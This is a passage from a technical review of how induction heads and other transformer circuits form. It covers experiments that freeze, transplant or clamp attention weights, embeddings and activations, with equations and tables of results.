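4. At the start, $M$ and $P$ are both random and the scores are noise. Raising the score for equal tokens helps as soon as the second layer passes on some of what it reads. The gradient of $s(a,a)$ with respect to $P$ is $M^\top e_a e_a^\top$. Adding this up over many tokens whose embeddings point in different directions gives something close to a multiple of $M^\top$, so training pushes $P$ towards $M^\top$.
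5. Once $P$ is close to a multiple $c$ of $M^\top$, the score becomes

$$s(a,b) \approx c\,(M^\top e_a)\cdot(M^\top e_b)$$

This is large for equal tokens, because it is the product of a vector with itself, and usually much smaller for different tokens, whose vectors are mostly unrelated, so the fixed matrix now matches equal tokens.

The embeddings can also move towards directions in which $M$ gives a clearer match. Zhong and Andreas froze $P$ too in their random transformer, so only changes to the embeddings could improve the match.

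*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports an experiment on language models with 0.6 billion parameters, which trained on 100 billion tokens and then on another 8 billion from much longer texts. In one condition, the query, key, value and output weights of every attention layer stayed at their pretrained values during the second stage. The embeddings, feed-forward layers and normalisation weights still trained, so the attention patterns could still change.

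These results don't mean that query and key weights learn nothing in ordinary training. The clamping experiments described later provide more evidence on this question.

### A universality theorem for Frozen-QK

Dong and colleagues also prove (Theorem 5.1) that one layer of Frozen-QK attention, whose query and key weights are frozen at random values, followed by a feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous causal function with compact support as closely as desired. A causal function's output at each position depends only on the inputs at that position and earlier ones. Compact support means, roughly, that the approximation only has to match the function on a bounded set of inputs.

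The proof treats each head as a random feature, one of many fixed functions that a trained readout combines. It builds on two earlier results, that standard transformers are universal approximators and that random features can replace chosen ones. The first result concerns stacks of many layers, and the short proof does not explain in detail why a single layer is enough.

Even as stated, the theorem sets no limit on the number of heads or the size of the feed-forward layer, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find suitable weights. It also doesn't imply that an induction head will form, because an induction circuit needs two layers and the theorem covers the induction task with only one. A single layer could solve the task by using many heads to gather the whole sequence at one position and a huge feed-forward layer to compute the answer. The retrieval experiment is therefore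 much better evidence for induction heads in Frozen-QK than the theorem is.

Dong and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain MixiT's failure at retrieval. With a constant attention pattern, a head's output is a linear function of its inputs, and induction is not linear. But MixiT's feed-forward layers are non-linear, so this argument doesn't rule out retrieval by a sufficiently large MixiT.

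### Tasks that need no particular attention pattern

MixiT did as well as the standard transformer on several other tasks.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal addition | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Modular addition (modulo 599) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

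MixiT's result on decimal addition shows that the task doesn't need attention that depends on the input, provided that the feed-forward layers can train. Embedding-only training had suggested that it did. Attention that ignores the input is probably enough because both numbers always have ten digits, so the digits to be added are always in the same positions, whereas in retrieval the position of the answer changes with the tokens.

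MixiT needs enough heads to do well on decimal addition. With 16 it scored only 34.7%, and the best settings that Dong and colleagues found used 64. Each head has its own random matrix, so more heads give the feed-forward layers more mixtures to work with. The number of heads made no difference for Yelp reviews. A review's overall tone probably depends more on which words it contains than on where they are.

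Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to test whether a task requires reasoning about its context. A good score from MixiT shows that the task can be done without input-dependent attention. A small gap between frozen and trained attention is harder to interpret, because training may not have made good use of attention. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports such a case. Freezing all attention weights at random values made little difference to networks that learned to classify sequences from labels alone, and it even helped on the CIFAR-10 image task. The exception was Pathfinder, a task in which the network has to tell whether a line connects two points. But a short period of pretraining could improve the same kind of network, so attention trained from labels alone was not working as well as it could. Freezing the feed-forward layers as well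 usually lowered accuracy.

### Counting with fixed attention or fixed embeddings

A counting task shows more precisely what the feed-forward layer has to take over when attention can't compare tokens. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) studied one-layer networks that label each token with the number of times it appears in the sequence. For "A B D D B B", the correct output is "1 3 2 2 3 3". Their main experiments used sequences of 10 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 32.

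In some networks, attention compared tokens in the usual way, and an extra marker stood at the start of each sequence. Behrens and colleagues show that the feed-forward layer then needs only one hidden neuron. In their construction, a token gives the same attention score to the marker as to every copy of itself, and a lower score to other tokens. If the token appears $k$ times among the 10, the marker's share of the attention is

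$$\frac{e}{(k+1)\,e + (10-k)}$$

where $e$ is Euler's number. This is about 19% for a token that appears once and 13% for one that appears five times, so the neuron can read the count from the marker's share. A trained network with two hidden neurons used the marker in much the same way.

Other networks learned a single attention pattern that they applied to every input. These could count too, but the construction needs a hidden neuron for each of the 32 tokens, because the feed-forward layer has to recognise every token separately. MixiT's successes may similarly depend on its feed-forward layers doing work that attention would otherwise do, though nobody has reverse-engineered those layers to check.

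Behrens and colleagues then repeated the experiments with the embedding table frozen at random values, with five runs per setting. When the embeddings had fewer dimensions than the alphabet had tokens, networks with frozen tables did worse than networks with learned ones. The difference was greatest for networks with the start marker and a softmax.

Overlapping embeddings explain this. Thirty-two vectors can all be perpendicular in 32 dimensions, but not in 16, where some tokens partly match others and distort the count. Training can arrange the vectors so that the overlaps do less damage, whereas a frozen table keeps its initial overlaps. In a very wide network, random vectors are already nearly perpendicular, so training has less to improve. Most language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors can't all be perpendicular.

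### Language modelling

On ordinary text, Frozen-QK came fairly close to the standard transformer, but MixiT did much worse. The table gives log perplexity, the average loss per token, on Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103) and educational web pages (Fineweb-edu).

| Text | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Taking the logarithm of perplexity makes the differences look smaller than they are. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Frozen-QK's perplexity was about 34% higher than the standard model's on Wikitext and 12% higher on Fineweb-edu, but it trained 24% faster. MixiT's perplexity was more than two and a half times the standard model's on both datasets.

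Dong and colleagues attribute MixiT's poor results to its lack of induction heads and similar circuits. This explanation is plausible, but a fixed random attention pattern also prevents every other kind of input-dependent attention. The experiment was small by current standards, with sequences of 256 tokens and 40,000 training steps.

### Counting the bits a network can memorise

The memorisation experiment repeats the one by Zhong and Andreas, with a random 9-bit answer for each of $512 \times 512$ pairs of numbers. The whole table therefore contains

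$$9 \times 512 \times 512 = 2{,}359{,}296 \text{ bits}$$

Multiplying this by the network's accuracy estimates how many bits it stored, and dividing by the number of trainable weights gives its bits per parameter. For Frozen-QK,

$$\frac{2{,}359{,}296 \times 0.69}{724{,}352} \approx 2.25$$

| Model | Accuracy | Trainable weights | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
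| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |

Dong and colleagues swap two of these figures in their discussion of the table, giving 1.13 for Frozen-QK and 2.25 for Frozen-MLP. The arithmetic supports the table, since $2{,}359{,}296 \times 0.19 / 394{,}880$ is about 1.13 for Frozen-MLP. The table's figures are also consistent with their conclusion that freezing the feed-forward weights does the most harm.

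Freezing the feed-forward weights halved the number of trainable weights, but accuracy fell by far more than half, so having fewer weights to train doesn't fully explain the lost storage. Freezing the query and key weights removed only 8% of the trainable weights, yet the model lost 31% of the answers. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers work together to store information.

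The standard network's true capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits per parameter, because it learned every answer. All the networks also trained for 10,000 steps at one learning rate, so a network that learned more slowly would appear to have less capacity. Larger versions of Frozen-QK and MixiT, with separately tuned settings, both memorised the whole table.

An experiment on a pretrained language model also links memorisation to the feed-forward layers. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes further training of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on data in which one passage recurred. When the passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, a model with frozen attention heads memorised 40 tokens of it on average, about 80% as many as a fully trainable model. When it appeared once in every 50,000, neither the model with frozen attention nor the one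 with frozen feed-forward layers could memorise it. The frozen heads had already learned from ordinary text, so the experiment shows that existing attention weights can be reused for new memories, but not how well random weights would work.

### Fixed attention in larger language models

Larger experiments in 2025 and 2026 also tested attention patterns that don't depend on the input, but used learned weights to produce them instead of MixiT's random matrices. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained models of 70 million to 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens. One variant computes its queries and keys from the same random vectors for every text, so the attention pattern is the same for all inputs. The pattern can still improve during training because the query and key weights are trained.

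Using this variant in every layer of the largest model raised perplexity on Wikitext from 38.1 to 84.8. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, fell from 22.9% to 1.3%. Alternating the altered layers with ordinary ones almost eliminated the damage, giving a perplexity of 39.3 and an accuracy of 22.0%. Skipping the altered layers in the trained model ruined its predictions, so those layers were useful.

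The induction circuit suggests one reason why such a mixture can work. A previous-token head has the same attention pattern for every input, so a layer with a fixed pattern could provide that head while an ordinary layer does the matching. The result for another variant is consistent with this explanation. That variant computes queries and keys directly from the token embeddings, so its attention depends on the input, but its keys contain no record of the preceding token for an induction head to match. A model with this variant in every layer had 3.3% accuracy on LAMBADA. However, Xue and colleagues did not look for induction heads, and other explanations are possible.

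In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) fixed the attention patterns of some heads partway through training. They picked the heads whose patterns varied least between inputs, replaced each pattern with an approximation of its average, and kept training the value and output weights. In a model with 1 billion parameters, fixing 25% of the heads halfway through training raised perplexity by 0.51%, and fixing 50% raised it by 2.03%. Those figures come from a single pretraining run.

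The choice of heads mattered more than the exact pattern. In a model with 124 million parameters, Li and colleagues tried five kinds of fixed attention pattern, including a random control, on 25% of the heads. All five raised perplexity by between 0.66% and 0.78%. Choosing the heads at random, while still giving them their average patterns, nearly doubled the increase. Timing mattered too. Fixing the heads at any point from 25% to 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by at most 0.72%, but fixing them after training raised it by 8.2%, because the other weights could not adapt.

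## Supplying a part ready-made from a trained network

Freezing a component at random values can show that a circuit can form without that component learning, but it gives little evidence about what delays the circuit in ordinary training, when every component can learn. Transplanting a trained component into a new network tests this more directly. If the plateau shrinks, learning that component caused at least part of the delay.

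Attention patterns are easier to move between networks than embedding tables or layers. An attention pattern is only a set of weights on positions, so any network that processes the same text can use it. The usefulness of an embedding table or layer depends on how the other layers process its output.

### Attention patterns for recalling facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on short biographies of invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. No attribute follows from the others, so a network can reliably complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of" only if it has stored that person's birthplace. Each attribute can be worded in 25 ways. For each person, the network trains on 20 of these wordings and is tested on the other five, so remembering whole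 sentences isn't enough.

A network that has learned how often each value occurs, but nothing about individuals, has a loss equal to the entropy of the values. For a birthplace drawn uniformly from 800 cities, that is $\log 800$, or about 6.7 nats. The main network had eight layers and 44 million weights outside its embedding tables. Its loss on attributes fell quickly to this level, stayed there for a while, then fell again as the network learned about individuals.

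Earlier studies of trained language models suggest that recall takes three steps. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers use the assembled name as a key and write stored facts about the person into the residual stream at that token. Attention in a late layer then carries the relevant fact to the position where the network has to predict it. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau is the time it takes for the attention steps to form. A network that had good attention patterns from the start should then skip it. They tested this with what they call attention patching:

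1. Train a reference network in the ordinary way and save checkpoints.
2. Start a second network from the same initial weights as the reference network.
3. Run one of the reference checkpoints and the second network side by side on the same text, layer by layer. At each layer, the reference network computes its attention patterns from its own residual stream, and the second network uses them in place of its own.
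4. Block the gradient at the borrowed patterns, so that training changes the second network and leaves the reference network as it was.

For one head of the second network, the output at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_j A^{\mathrm{ref}}_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

where $A^{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from the reference checkpoint. The patterns still differ from text to text, unlike the fixed matrices in MixiT. As in clamping, the second network's own query and key weights get no gradient, and the rest of it trains as usual.

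Patterns from later checkpoints generally made the task easier to learn, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the second network had no plateau. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were considerably worse than those of the untrained network.

A fully trained reference network could leak the answers to the second network. It has learned where each person was born, and its attention patterns might differ from person to person in ways that the second network could exploit. Such leakage can't explain the improvement within the plateau, though, because the reference network still got almost no attributes right at that stage.

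### How the error signal reaches the name

The harmful early patterns make sense once one follows the gradient backwards. Suppose the network predicts the wrong city, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at that position. The part of the error signal that reaches an earlier position $j$ through this head is

$$A^{\mathrm{ref}}_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)^{\top} g_i$$

so it is proportional to the attention that position $j$ receives. To store the right city under the right person, the feed-forward layers need the signal to reach the name.

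Suppose 40 tokens come before the city and three of them are the name. Uniform attention then puts 7.5% of its weight on the name. A pattern that puts 2% there passes back about a quarter as much signal to the name, and one that puts 60% there passes back eight times as much. The rest of the signal goes to tokens where it does little good.

Early in training, a network can reduce its loss fastest by learning which kinds of value follow which kinds of sentence. For example, "is a native of" is followed by a city, whoever the person is. This favors attention to the wording over the name. Zucchet and colleagues measured attention at the point where the network predicts the first token of an attribute. The name received unusually little attention in this early phase, then increasingly more during the plateau. They acknowledge that these measurements, taken during ordinary training, are only correlational.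 A head can also attend strongly to a token without copying anything useful from it. The patching experiment partly addresses these limitations by showing that the attention patterns themselves affect how fast the network learns.

This experiment doesn't show which attention patterns matter, because the second network was given the patterns of every head in all eight layers at once. The attention measurements point to the late step that carries facts away from the name. The first-layer step that assembles the name appeared within a few hundred training steps, probably too early to account for a long plateau. Supplying the patterns of one layer at a time would better show which ones matter.

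Another explanation for the plateau is statistical. A network has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that a birthplace belongs to that person, and the plateau did grow almost in proportion to the number of people. But the patched networks also had to learn about each person from repeated biographies, and with good patterns their loss began to fall without a plateau. The two explanations may be compatible, because when each person appears rarely, the evidence that names matter builds up slowly and the attention circuit takes longer to form.

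Zucchet and colleagues also varied when patching begins. In one version, a network trains normally until some step and then keeps using the attention patterns from its own checkpoint at that step, which amounts to freezing its attention. They reset the optimiser at the switch, which reduced a temporary jump in the loss but didn't remove it. These runs supported the same conclusions. The plateau also appeared when they replaced the attention layers with recurrent ones, which pass information along the sequence one token at a time, so it is not specific to attention. They suggest that any such network has to learn which earlier tokens contributed to an error.

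The patching experiments used a single random seed. Zucchet and colleagues justify this by noting that their ordinary runs varied little across five seeds, but patched runs might vary more.

### Pretrained vectors for numbers

Zhong and Andreas trained embeddings around frozen random layers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) did the reverse in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, where they trained new layers above a frozen, already trained embedding table. The model had to answer addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", phrased in five ways. No number in a question exceeded 260, so each number and each sum was a single token.

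Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 12 layers and 124 million weights. When trained on addition from random weights, it got 53.95% of the test questions right. They then gave it the token embeddings from the pretrained GPT-2, froze them and trained all the other weights from random values. This version reached 100% and learned much faster. The result held for five random seeds.

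The pretrained table has a structure that suits decimal arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to it, which breaks the vectors for successive numbers down into waves, and found that the waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave of period $T$ arranges the numbers on a circle, as in the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and returns to the same point every $T$ numbers. With $T=10$, the numbers 3, 13 and 93 land on the same point, so the point gives the last digit. With $T=2$, it shows whether the number is odd or even. Periods of 5 and 2.5 both separate numbers by their remainder after division by 5, since a wave of period 2.5 repeats exactly twice every 5 numbers.

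Long waves give the rough size of a number. In the example, they favour answers near 108, while a wave of period 10 favours 98, 108 and 118 equally. Neither is enough alone, but together they pick out 108. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 2 in a larger model, GPT-2-XL, its answer was still correctly odd or even 99.6% of the time. With only a wave of period 520, its exact answer was wrong more than 96% of the time, although its guesses clustered around the right number.

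After they fine-tuned this larger model on the addition questions, it answered 99.7% of them correctly. Filtering waves out of its attention and feed-forward outputs reduced its accuracy as follows, where long waves are those with periods above about 10.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

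Feed-forward layers mostly handle the answer's rough size, and attention mostly handles remainders. The errors fit this account. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, answers were off by amounts like 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without short waves in attention, answers were off by less than 6.

GPT-2-XL trained from scratch reached 94.4%, had no such short waves in its embeddings, and gave wrong answers that were off by at most 2. So the waves come from pretraining on text, and the fine-tuned model depends on them. It is less certain that they also explain why the transplant into GPT-2-small worked, because the pretrained table differs from a random one in many ways and includes the words in the questions as well as the numbers. Removing the short waves from the table before the transplant would test this.

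The comparison also changed two things at once, because the baseline network trained its own embeddings while the other network's table was both pretrained and frozen. Freezing a table leaves fewer weights for memorising the training questions, which might help by itself. Testing a frozen random table, or the pretrained table with its number vectors shuffled, would separate the two effects. The standard GPT-2 design also uses one table as both embedding and unembedding. If Zhou and colleagues kept that design, the transplant also supplied output vectors arranged by the same waves. This could matter because random layers with trained embeddings but a random unembedding had failed to generalise on modular addition.

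### A copied start for a network that would otherwise grok

Number vectors have to suit the task to be useful. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small feed-forward network on a quarter of all sums modulo 113 with each of four kinds of input vector. The network grokked with one-hot vectors, which give each number its own coordinate and no relation to other numbers, and with vectors from a general-purpose OpenAI text-embedding model. The general-purpose vectors probably reflect decimal digits, which matter little modulo 113. Progress was steadier with binary digits. With waves that repeat every 113 numbers, the network generalised as soon as it fitted the training sums.

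Working out good vectors by hand requires knowing the solution, and a choice that helps with one task may not help with another. Binary digits, for instance, did not remove the sudden jump in modular multiplication. Xu and colleagues therefore get the vectors from a smaller network that has partly learned the same task, a method they call GrokTransfer. The large network's embedding table is a product of two matrices,

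$$E_T = A\,B$$

where $A$ starts as a copy of the small network's table and $B$ starts at random values. $B$ is there to fit the sizes together. In the main example, the small network has vectors of length 4 and the large one needs vectors of length 128, so $A$ is $113 \times 4$ and $B$ is $4 \times 128$. This is a copied start, which later training can improve on, whereas Zhou and colleagues used a frozen copy.

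The large network then improved almost continuously on unseen sums, with hardly any of the delay typical of grokking. The copied values may contain useful structure, or the table's narrow shape may leave the network less room to memorise. Xu and colleagues copied the small network's table at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), which helps to separate these explanations. All eight copies had the same shape, but the large network did better the more the small one had already generalised. Only copies from a small network that had grokked gave nearly perfect generalisation with little delay. So the values in the table matter, much as the age of the checkpoint mattered in the attention patching experiment.

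The table can come from a small network that is still inaccurate. For an eight-layer transformer, Xu and colleagues took the table from a small feed-forward network when that network first reached 30% accuracy on unseen sums. Training the small network took 2.8 seconds of computing time and training the transformer with this table took 71 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for a transformer trained from scratch. They tuned the training settings separately for each method. A transformer uses its input vectors quite differently from a feed-forward network, so the success of the transfer suggests that the useful structure lies in how the numbers are arranged relative to each other.

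According to Xu and colleagues, Furuta and colleagues (2024) suggested that transferring weights or embeddings from a network that has generalised on another task may speed up grokking. Xu and colleagues object that this requires training on extra data, which their own method avoids.

### What a frozen copy can and can't provide

The GrokTransfer proof uses a frozen copy and shows how a poor network can supply a good embedding. Its task is a noisy version of XOR. Each input has two informative coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each $1$ or $-1$, and the label is their product. The other coordinates are noise of size $\varepsilon$. In the accompanying experiment, each input had 80,000 coordinates, $\varepsilon$ was 0.05, and the network trained on 400 examples. The noise vector was about ten times as long as the informative part, so a large network could easily memorise the examples by their noise.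 It did so by epoch 5 and began to generalise only around epoch 80.

A small network with three hidden neurons ended up with about 75% accuracy. Xu and colleagues prove that no network with three such neurons can do better, because the task has four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and needs a neuron for each. But the small network did learn to ignore most of the noise. Its three neurons responded to the directions $(-1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Leaving out the noise, they turn the four combinations into these vectors:

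| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Label | Values of the three neurons before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $1$ | $(0,\,0,\,-2)$ |
| $(-1,-1)$ | $1$ | $(0,\,0,\,2)$ |
| $(-1,1)$ | $-1$ | $(2,\,-2,\,0)$ |
| $(1,-1)$ | $-1$ | $(-2,\,2,\,0)$ |

The small network sets negative values to zero, as many networks do, so the first row becomes $(0,0,0)$ and the network cannot recognise $(1,1)$. The large network uses the values from before this cut-off, which keep all four combinations well apart. The noise in this experiment is small, on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{p/n}$, or about 0.04, where $p$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ the number of examples.

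In the theorem, the copied embedding and the output weights stay fixed and only the layer between them is trained. Under conditions on the noise, step size and width, after one step of gradient descent the network will, with high probability, classify all the training examples correctly and have a tiny error on new ones. Xu and colleagues fixed the embedding to simplify the analysis, and they note that the result would also hold if the embedding were trained too.

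A frozen copy can also block learning. If the small network has only one neuron, which responds to $(1,-1)$, the two combinations with label $-1$ become $2$ and $-2$, and both combinations with label $1$ become roughly zero, with noise on either side. The large network has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input), so the sign of its output depends only on the sign of the number it receives. Both labels occur with both signs, so training the later layers cannot separate them. If the copied weights were only a starting point and not frozen, the network could still repair its embedding.

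A frozen copy is usually easier to interpret than a copied start when studying how circuits form. If the network learns the task with a frozen copy, the later layers have learned it using exactly the vectors the experimenter supplied. If the copy is only a starting point and continues to train, the final table may have little in common with it, and the benefit may come entirely from the first few hundred steps. A frozen copy's failure is more ambiguous than its success, because the copy may lack something the task requires.

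### Half of an embedding table, and all of the layers

A transplant can include everything that fits. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the output of pseudorandom number generators. The kind that they studied keeps a hidden number $s$ and updates it by a simple rule,

$$s_i = (a\,s_{i-1} + c) \bmod m$$

It then mixes the bits of $s_i$, drops half of them and rotates the rest, so that bits pushed off one end return at the other. The network receives a series of these outputs and must predict the next one, for values of $a$ and $c$ absent from training. The task gets harder as $m$ grows.

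With $m = 2^{20}$, a transformer trained from a random start was still stuck after 75,000 steps, with 4% accuracy at the 640th output. A transformer that started from the weights of one trained on $m = 2^{18}$ avoided the long stagnation. Tao and Barkeshli copied all the transformer layers, but they could copy the embeddings of only half the tokens, because the generator has 512 possible outputs with $m = 2^{18}$ and 1,024 with $m = 2^{20}$. They started the other embeddings at random values and then trained the whole network.

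This allows a comparison within a single network. If the copied embeddings matter, the network should at first do better with the 512 familiar tokens than with the 512 new ones, even though both groups pass through the same layers. If the layers account for the whole benefit, the network should soon do about equally well with both groups. The accuracy curves for these runs combine all the tokens, so they don't show which is the case.

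Indirect evidence points to the embeddings. In a trained table, the vectors group tokens by the pattern of zeros in their binary form, treating rotations of a pattern as the same. The direction of greatest variation corresponds to the number of zeros, and the next to the number of separate runs of zeros. This grouping makes sense for a generator that rotates its output, and Tao and Barkeshli found the same rule at larger values of $m$. If each copied vector stays with the same integer, every copied token gains one leading zero in the larger vocabulary. Their zero counts all rise by one, so they keep their order along the main direction.

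They also tracked how far each part of a three-layer network was from its final weights. In training from scratch, the embeddings settled into a usable form first, and the later layers then changed more quickly. With the copied start, the embeddings were usable almost at once. This tracking only measures progress, so it can't show that the embeddings caused the later layers to speed up. Copying only the embedding table, or only the layers, would test this more directly. A later section covers experiments that give the embeddings their own learning rate.

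Changing the training data can provide some of the same benefit without copying any weights. Tao and Barkeshli trained a randomly initialised network with a little data from a smaller generator mixed in, starting at 1% of the sequences and falling to zero over 50,000 steps. This eased the stagnation, but not as much as starting from copied weights did. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

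Zucchet and colleagues did something similar with their biographies. They trained a network on a subset of the people first and then on everyone. When the dataset contained many people, this network ended up storing more information about them than one trained on everyone from the start. Presumably the attention circuit forms quickly on the small group and then works for new names. When they later trained finished networks on entirely new people, the attention patterns hardly changed, but the networks quickly lost much of the information they had stored about the original people. That fits with attention being reusable and the feed-forward layers holding the facts.

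### A trained first layer under a fresh second layer

Tao and Barkeshli kept the transformer layers together, so each layer still received the kind of input it had trained on. Singh and colleagues separated a first layer from the second layer it had trained with, and found that where the weights came from made a large difference.

Singh and colleagues trained three two-layer networks on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", each from a different random seed. All three formed induction circuits, with several previous-token heads in the first layer. The researchers then froze each network's trained first layer and embeddings, and trained a fresh second layer on top. The fresh layer started from the first seed's random values in all three cases, and had working previous-token heads beneath it from the first training step.

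Across the three runs, the second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from the same seed as the second layer's starting weights than when it came from either of the other two. This suggests that having a previous-token head was not all that mattered.

Singh and colleagues attribute this to routing, since each network settles on its own directions for the previous-token record. Leaving normalisation aside, let $R$ be any rotation of the residual stream. If the first layer writes $Rx$ where it would otherwise have written $x$, the second layer can compensate exactly by using $W_Q R^{\top}$ in place of $W_Q$:

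$$(W_Q R^{\top})(R x) = W_Q x$$

The same holds for the keys and values. Two networks can therefore carry out the same computation with weights that don't fit together.

Random starting weights have no preferred direction on average, so this alone doesn't explain why one set of directions suits the fresh second layer better than another. The likely reason is that the matching first layer was trained beneath a second layer that started from the same random values. The error signal that shaped the first layer passed back through that second layer's weights, so the first layer learned to write its records in directions that those starting weights could already read fairly well. The other two first layers had adapted to different second layers.

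The transplant with matching seeds therefore supplies both a previous-token head and a coding adapted to the layer above, and some of the increase in speed must come from that coding. The runs with mismatched seeds lack this advantage, so they probably measure more fairly how much a ready-made previous-token head helps a second layer that has to find the head's output unaided.

Because only one starting point was used for the second layer, the first layer from the matching seed may simply have been better than the other two for any second layer. Combining all three first layers with all three second-layer starting points would settle this. The first layer that gives the fastest training should change with the second layer's seed if matching matters, and stay the same if quality matters. Singh and colleagues present their result as a warning about transplanted weights, and a few runs are enough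 for that purpose.

The warning applies less to the other transplants. Zhou and colleagues put a pretrained table under layers that had never trained with it, and all five random seeds reached 100%, so an unfamiliar coding need not be a serious obstacle when twelve layers can adapt to it. GrokTransfer places a random matrix between the copied table and the rest of the network, so the later layers can't receive a coding they are already fitted to. Attention patterns refer to positions and have no directions to match. But the second network of Zucchet and colleagues started from the same initial weights as the reference network. A head in the reference network may have learned to attend to names partly because its initial value weights happened to copy names well, and the corresponding head in the second network began with those same weights. Repeating the experiment from a different initialisation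 would show how much the shared starting weights contributed.

Singh and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by clamping activations, which let them specify what a step of the circuit computes without using another network's weights.

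## Clamping activations during training to take an induction head apart

Singh and colleagues used activation clamps to find out which steps of the induction circuit hold one another up during training.

The transformer has two attention layers with eight heads each, no feed-forward layers and a residual stream of width 64. A frozen, pretrained image network turns each image of a handwritten character from the Omniglot collection into a vector. Most experiments used 50 characters, one image of each, and five labels. This gives 78,400 training sequences of the form "A 0 B 1 A", and the loss includes only the label predicted for the final character.

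After the plateau at 50% accuracy and the phase change, the network also handled 100 characters it had never seen and pairs of labels that had never occurred together. It had therefore learned to match and copy in general, not just memorised the training sequences.

The clamps act on the five steps of the induction circuit listed in the first section: previous-token attention (1), previous-token copying (2), routing (3), matching (4) and label copying (5). Singh and colleagues split routing in two, since queries and keys are used for matching (3qk) and values are used for label copying (3v).

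### Training with one second-layer head

All eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree. Head 3 was the strongest, and the trained network still reached 98% accuracy when the experimenters switched off the other seven, so those seven were mostly redundant by the end of training.

To see whether the spare heads matter during training, Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same initial weights once for each second-layer head, with the other second-layer heads turned off. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, but the phase change came later than with all eight heads active, and at a different time for each head.

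Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and was also the first to emerge in the full network, which suggests a race between heads. The rest of the ranking fits this explanation less well, since Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest alone. When Head 3 trained with any one other head, the loss curve was close to that of the full network. Across five seeds, heads that learned quickly alone tended to become stronger in the full network, though the correlation was loose.

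For the main clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only Head 3 active in the second layer, because other active heads can compensate for a clamped one. In a separate experiment with all the heads active, they clamped one head so that it always split its attention equally between the two labels and couldn't help choose between them. The usual phase change still appeared because the other heads learned the task.

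### How each clamp works

Clamping previous-token attention (step 1) makes one first-layer head put all its attention on the preceding position, regardless of its query and key weights. The head's value and output weights still train.

Clamping the whole first layer (steps 1 and 2) is harder, because the second layer must receive the records of preceding tokens in some set of directions, and any choice of directions might help or hinder that layer. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by using two passes through the network, for example on the sequence "A 0 B 1 A".

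1. In the first pass, the second layer receives the embeddings of "A A 0 B A". Each middle position holds its predecessor, and the final position holds the query character. The second layer computes its attention pattern from this input, and the program stores the pattern.
2. In the second pass, the second layer receives the embeddings of the original sequence, "A 0 B 1 A", and applies the stored pattern to them.

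The head thus chooses positions based on the preceding tokens and copies from the tokens at those positions. Singh and colleagues note that this makes the task a little easier than the real one, because the record and the label no longer overlap in one vector. The imitation also makes the task harder in one way, because the first and last positions also hold "A" in the first pass and can attract attention. In the second pass, these positions contribute an image instead of a label, which the value and output weights can learn to ignore.

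Clamping the match (steps 1, 2, 3qk and 4) means setting Head 3's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else, which leaves only the copying to be learned.

Clamping the copy (steps 3v and 5) replaces the network's output. The head's attention scores for the two labels, before the softmax, become the output scores for those labels, and every other label gets a score of minus one billion. If $s_0$ is the score for the correct label and $s_1$ the score for the wrong one, the loss is

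$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_0 - s_1)}\big)$$

When the two scores are equal, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, the same as on the ordinary plateau. This clamp therefore does the copying and also limits the answer to the two labels in the sequence.

### From six loss curves to three subcircuits

| Steps clamped | Steps left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 sequences |
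| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Much the same |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | A much sharper phase change, lasting about 75,000 |
| 1, 2, 3qk, 4 (match) | 3v, 5 | Smooth exponential decay, no plateau |
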